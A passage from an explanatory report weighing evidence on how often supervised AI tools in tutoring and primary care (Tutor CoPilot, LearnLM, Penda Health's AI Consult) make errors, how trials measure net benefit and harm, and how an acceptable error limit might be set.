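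The researchers suggest that learners in the third group noticed the errors and thought harder about the problems as a result. That fits the extra time, and learners did rate the feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors. But the experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation. The odd result for the second group may also be chance, since each group had only about 63 people, and a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't establish that the two groups differ. (On whether learners found the wrong feedback more or less useful, the published summary contradicts itself.)

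Wrong feedback may still do harm. A pupil using a tool that is wrong once in several hundred messages has much less chance to become suspicious than someone whose feedback is wrong twelve times out of twelve. Learners who knew less to begin with were also worse at recognising the wrong feedback.

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied people learning science and technology subjects online with a chatbot that sometimes made factual errors. Most struggled to detect the errors, even with reading materials and internet search. The errors they missed harmed their learning and their confidence in their own ability. The study was quasi-experimental, so it is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial, but the result is consistent with older research. Li and Hsu (2023) cite several studies in which people were less likely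 to master a simple task when researchers deliberately gave them inaccurate feedback. Heickal and Lan (2026), in *A Classroom Study of LLM-generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, likewise found that the effect of test-case feedback in programming classes depended critically on whether the feedback was valid.

These findings are compatible if the harm depends on whether the learner notices the error. Learners who notice one lose time and get confused, though they may also do some useful thinking, while those who miss it learn something false. This is a problem for supervised tools, because a mistake that a qualified teacher has just read and approved is probably one that a 13-year-old will miss too. Errors that get past a tutor are therefore likely to cause harm more often than the model's errors overall.

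### Trials of whole tools

Most of the evidence on results comes from trials that compare professionals who have a tool with professionals who don't.

#### Tutor CoPilot

Wang and colleagues randomly gave some tutors access to Tutor CoPilot. The analysis covers 783 tutors and 4,136 sessions with pupils in grades three to six. Pupils had to pass a short quiz on each topic before moving on. They passed in 62% of sessions when the tutor didn't have the tool and 66% when the tutor did. For the lowest-rated third of tutors, the pass rate was 56% without the tool and 65% with it.

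The 4-point gain is the effect of offering the tool, which tutors used in only about 30% of the sessions where they had it. The researchers estimate that using it produces a 14-point gain, assuming that access makes no difference when the tutor doesn't use it. They found no significant improvement in end-of-year test scores, the outcome they had originally registered. But most pupils had some tutors with the tool and some without, so the test was a poor measure of its effect.

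The study contains no count of factual errors in the suggestions. A gain of four percentage points over 2,014 sessions is about 81 extra passes. That could mean that 81 pupils passed because of the tool and none failed because of it, or that 101 passed because of it and 20 failed because a tutor forwarded something wrong or confusing.

#### LearnLM

In the LearnLM trial, which involved 165 pupils at five schools, the main question was how well pupils did on the first problem of the next topic. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* gives these success rates:

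| Help the pupil received | Same question, second try | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| LearnLM, supervised by a tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |
| Tutor alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that LearnLM's result for the next topic was 5.5 percentage points higher than that of tutors alone, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The paper calls this a clear advantage, but the data are also compatible with no advantage or a slight disadvantage. The team estimates a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better than tutors alone, and a probability of over 99.9% that supervised LearnLM was better than the pre-written hints.

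The pupils never saw the five known errors because tutors had corrected them. The trial therefore measured LearnLM with a tutor checking every message, and it provides little evidence about LearnLM alone. The comparison was also slightly uneven, as a reader's comment on No More Marking's post points out, because a tutor reviewed LearnLM's messages before they were sent, while nobody checked the messages human tutors wrote themselves.

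#### Penda Health

Penda has run two large comparisons of the automatic version of AI Consult. In the first, Korom and colleagues analysed 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where a random half of the clinicians had the tool. Physician raters judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, the latter being about one fewer for every 14 visits. When Penda telephoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda had answers for fewer than 40% of patients.

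The second comparison was a trial designed to measure effects on patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis.

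| Outcome within 14 days | With AI Consult (4,693 patients) | Without (4,654 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Death or admission to hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

Treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with an interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The adjustment matters because clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients at one clinic but only 90 of 675 at another. If failure rates differ between clinics, the raw totals partly reflect those differences. An NPR story, Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), reports the 23% as a decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. This description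 omits the higher raw count.

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the notes and rated diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness higher when the clinician had AI Consult. They also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 768 of the 1,000 alerts fully or in part. If they followed the 42 at the same rate, about 32 of those patients received care influenced by bad advice. The reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 serious events to the tool.

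### What an average effect leaves out

Trials like these measure a net effect. The result combines any harm from the tool's errors with everything else the tool changed, so the result alone doesn't show how large that harm was.

Suppose 1% of the drafts that tutors approved in the LearnLM trial contained an error. That would be 27 errors. Suppose also that each occurred in a different one of the 467 sessions and cut the pupil's chance of solving the next problem by 20 percentage points, a large effect. The average success rate would fall by about 1.2 points. Without the errors, LearnLM's advantage would have been 6.7 points instead of 5.5, a difference too small to detect with an interval nearly 14 points wide.

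Rare severe harm is even harder to detect. If AI Consult's advice led to a death or hospital admission in one visit in 10,000, there would be a 63% chance of no such case among the 4,693 patients in the trial's AI group. A single case would be one of 14 events in that group, compared with 17 in the other. Yet at that rate, the tool would seriously harm about 40 patients a year at Penda, which has about 400,000 visits annually. Agweyu and colleagues say their trial wasn't powered to detect rare severe harm and that finding no difference isn't evidence of equal safety. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in patients' outcomes.

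Averages can also hide rare benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinician at Penda, told NPR that she had mistaken a four-month-old boy's fever and stuffy nose for a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, she said, the child would have gone home. He might well have been no worse 14 days later, so his case would have counted as a success on the trial's main outcome with or without the alert.

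Some outcome measures can look better when care is worse. In Korom and colleagues' study, 7.9% of patients who had been given inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones, presumably because patients like to leave with a prescription. A tool that reduced unnecessary antibiotic prescribing might therefore look worse on this measure.

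#### Working back from the bad outcomes

Reviewing individual cases tells researchers more about severe harm than comparing averages does. For each death, emergency or complaint, they check the log for what the tool advised and what the professional did, then judge whether different advice would have helped.

Korom and colleagues reviewed 12 patient safety reports, seven from the AI group and five from the group without access to the tool, and found none in which the tool's advice had created a new risk. In three cases from the AI group, the tool had failed to suggest a safer alternative, for example when a clinician prescribed a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy. In three others, it had given a useful warning that the clinician missed or didn't follow. In three cases from the group without access, the tool had logged warnings that nobody could see and that might have prevented the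 problem. One of these three patients, a young adult with chest pain, died.

Case review can find a single harmful suggestion among thousands, which a comparison of averages cannot do. But it depends on somebody noticing and reporting the harm. Twelve reports from nearly 40,000 visits is very few, and a patient who got worse at home and went to another hospital might never appear in Penda's system. Reviewers also know how each case ended, which makes it easy to overestimate how clear a warning would have seemed at the time.

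No study has connected the two kinds of data. A team could audit a random sample of approved suggestions, identify the wrong ones, and compare outcomes for the pupils or patients who received them with outcomes for similar ones who received correct suggestions. That would provide an estimate of the share of uncaught errors that cause harm, which is a guess in most versions of the chain.

### How often professionals are wrong on their own

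How bad a 1% error rate in AI suggestions sounds depends on how often professionals themselves are wrong. It sounds good if they are wrong 5% of the time, but few studies of suggestion tools report the professionals' error rate.

Reviewers in the LearnLM trial could also have counted errors in the human tutors' own messages, since the tutors typed them into the same chat system. No More Marking notes that the paper doesn't give an error rate for human tutors, and says it is "not insane" to think that an ordinary teacher might make one error in every thousand "messages" spoken in class. No More Marking acknowledges that this is a guess, but it is a reasonable one.

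The gap has practical causes. When a tutor corrects a model's draft, the log records the edit, so possible errors can be found with no extra work. Nobody corrects a human tutor's message before it goes out, so someone has to read every message to find the mistakes. Much professional work is also spoken and leaves no text to check. And staff who agree to test a new tool may be less willing to have their own mistakes audited.

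Penda's studies include figures for clinicians working without AI, and they are high. Physicians found safety concerns in 37% of the notes that clinicians had written before consulting the first version of AI Consult, and potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of the tool's responses. These two rates aren't directly comparable, because the clinician had to examine a patient and make decisions while the model only had to comment on the result, and clinicians may have consulted it more often on difficult cases. In the 2025 study, the published reductions imply that clinicians without the tool made a treatment error in about 57% of visits and a diagnostic error in about 35%. The physicians who judged these errors often disagreed with each other, so the rates are less reliable than the difference between clinicians with and without the tool.

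In other studies, models and professionals answer the same written cases. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* reports that models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than local clinicians in Rwanda on a five-point scale, with similar findings from Kenya. But an older model did worse than specialists in a study cited in the review *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*. Its advice on removing the source of an infection was inadequate in 9% of cases, compared with 1% to 4% for the specialists. In the Beijing study of consent forms, only the model's forms contained invented facts. How well a model compares depends a lot on whether it is compared with a specialist or with a generalist who has ten minutes per patient.

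#### When a tool with errors is still worth having

The relevant comparison for a supervised tool is between the same professional's work with and without it, because the tool prevents some of the professional's mistakes and adds some of its own. In an invented example, a tool makes one suggestion per visit and 1% of its suggestions are wrong. Clinicians miss 60% of the wrong ones, while the good suggestions prevent a fifth of the clinicians' own mistakes.

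| In 10,000 visits | Clinicians who are wrong in 5% of visits | Clinicians who are wrong in 2% of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes without the tool | 500 | 200 |
| Mistakes the tool prevents | 100 | 40 |
| Mistakes the tool adds | 60 | 60 |
| Mistakes with the tool | 460 | 220 |

The same tool helps the first group and makes the second group worse. To break even, it could be wrong up to 1.67% of the time with the first group but only 0.67% of the time with the second. No single error rate is acceptable for everybody, because the answer depends on how good the users already are. (Better clinicians may also catch more of the tool's errors, which would help them.)

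The trial results fit this pattern. Tutor CoPilot's benefit shrank as tutors' ratings rose. In the simulated Spanish consultations, the assistant helped overall but seemed to lower accuracy on the cases doctors found easiest. A company that tests a tool on its weakest staff could therefore overestimate the benefit of giving it to everyone.

The table's main weakness is that it counts all mistakes equally. In the audit of AI Consult's first version, the tool led clinicians to reduce or remove a risk in 118 visits, and they adopted potentially harmful advice in 67. The benefit outweighs the potential harm if the 67 cases were no more serious on average than the 118, but the totals don't show whether they were.

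### A limit on errors or a test of net benefit

People who approve these tools can set a maximum error rate or accept any tool that does more good than harm.

One argument for a strict limit on errors is that a tool usually harms different people from those it helps. A patient who receives a wrong dose does not benefit from a stranger's improved diagnosis. People in medicine and teaching accept some trade-offs of this kind, but they tend to demand more of a product that introduces new mistakes than of one that only fails to prevent old ones.

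A model's mistake about probability can reach pupils in every school that uses it, whereas a human tutor's reaches only that tutor's pupils. No More Marking adds that schools have long had effective ways of dealing with human error. When a teacher makes a mistake in front of a class, two or three pupils look puzzled and one of them says so. A pupil using a chatbot alone has no classmates to check with and may not know what to do about a suspected mistake. The post also argues that an AI tutor must be judged against textbooks as well as human teachers, and a textbook can be nearly free of errors by its second edition.

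Errors can also reduce a tool's benefits. In a separate study at Penda that Agweyu and colleagues cite, clinicians said they lost confidence in AI Consult when it gave advice that didn't suit their clinics. In the audit, clinicians left a potentially harmful plan in place in 362 visits even though the tool had offered helpful guidance. Agweyu and colleagues think the bad advice partly explains why clinicians ignored the good. If so, errors also do harm by leading people to disregard later suggestions that are correct, an effect missing from the chain at the start of this section.

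The argument that these tools have a net benefit starts by comparing them with having no tool. Njeri told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask. If the team refused a tool because it was wrong 1% of the time, those patients would still be seen by clinicians who sometimes make mistakes. The LearnLM trial has a lower-stakes example. Pre-written hints can be checked until they are practically free of errors, so they would pass any limit on error rates. Yet only 65.4% of the pupils who got one solved the problem on their second try, compared with 93.0% of those with supervised LearnLM.

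An error limit can also encourage developers to make a tool say less or stick to safe remarks that nobody needs. Such a tool would make fewer errors but also prevent fewer mistakes. A limit on the overall error rate also ignores severity, so it could rule out the second tool in the first table of this section, which did a sixth of the harm.

The arguments for judging a tool by its net benefit are the most convincing, except for severe errors, where the arguments for a limit are stronger. A trial of ordinary size can show whether a tool improves average results despite its minor errors, but it is too small to rule out an occasional fatal one. It makes more sense to list potentially fatal errors in advance and set a separate, very low limit for them.

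A clinic can work backwards through the chain to find that limit. Suppose it will accept no more than one severe harm per 100,000 suggestions, and expects clinicians to miss 60% of severe errors and 10% of the missed ones to cause severe harm. The rate of severe errors must then be below one in 6,000 (1 / (100,000 × 0.6 × 0.1)). By the rule of three, auditors would have to read about 18,000 randomly chosen suggestions without finding a severe error to show that the tool meets this limit. That is a lot of reading, but far easier than recruiting 139,000 patients, and the clinic could do it in shadow mode before any patient was at risk.
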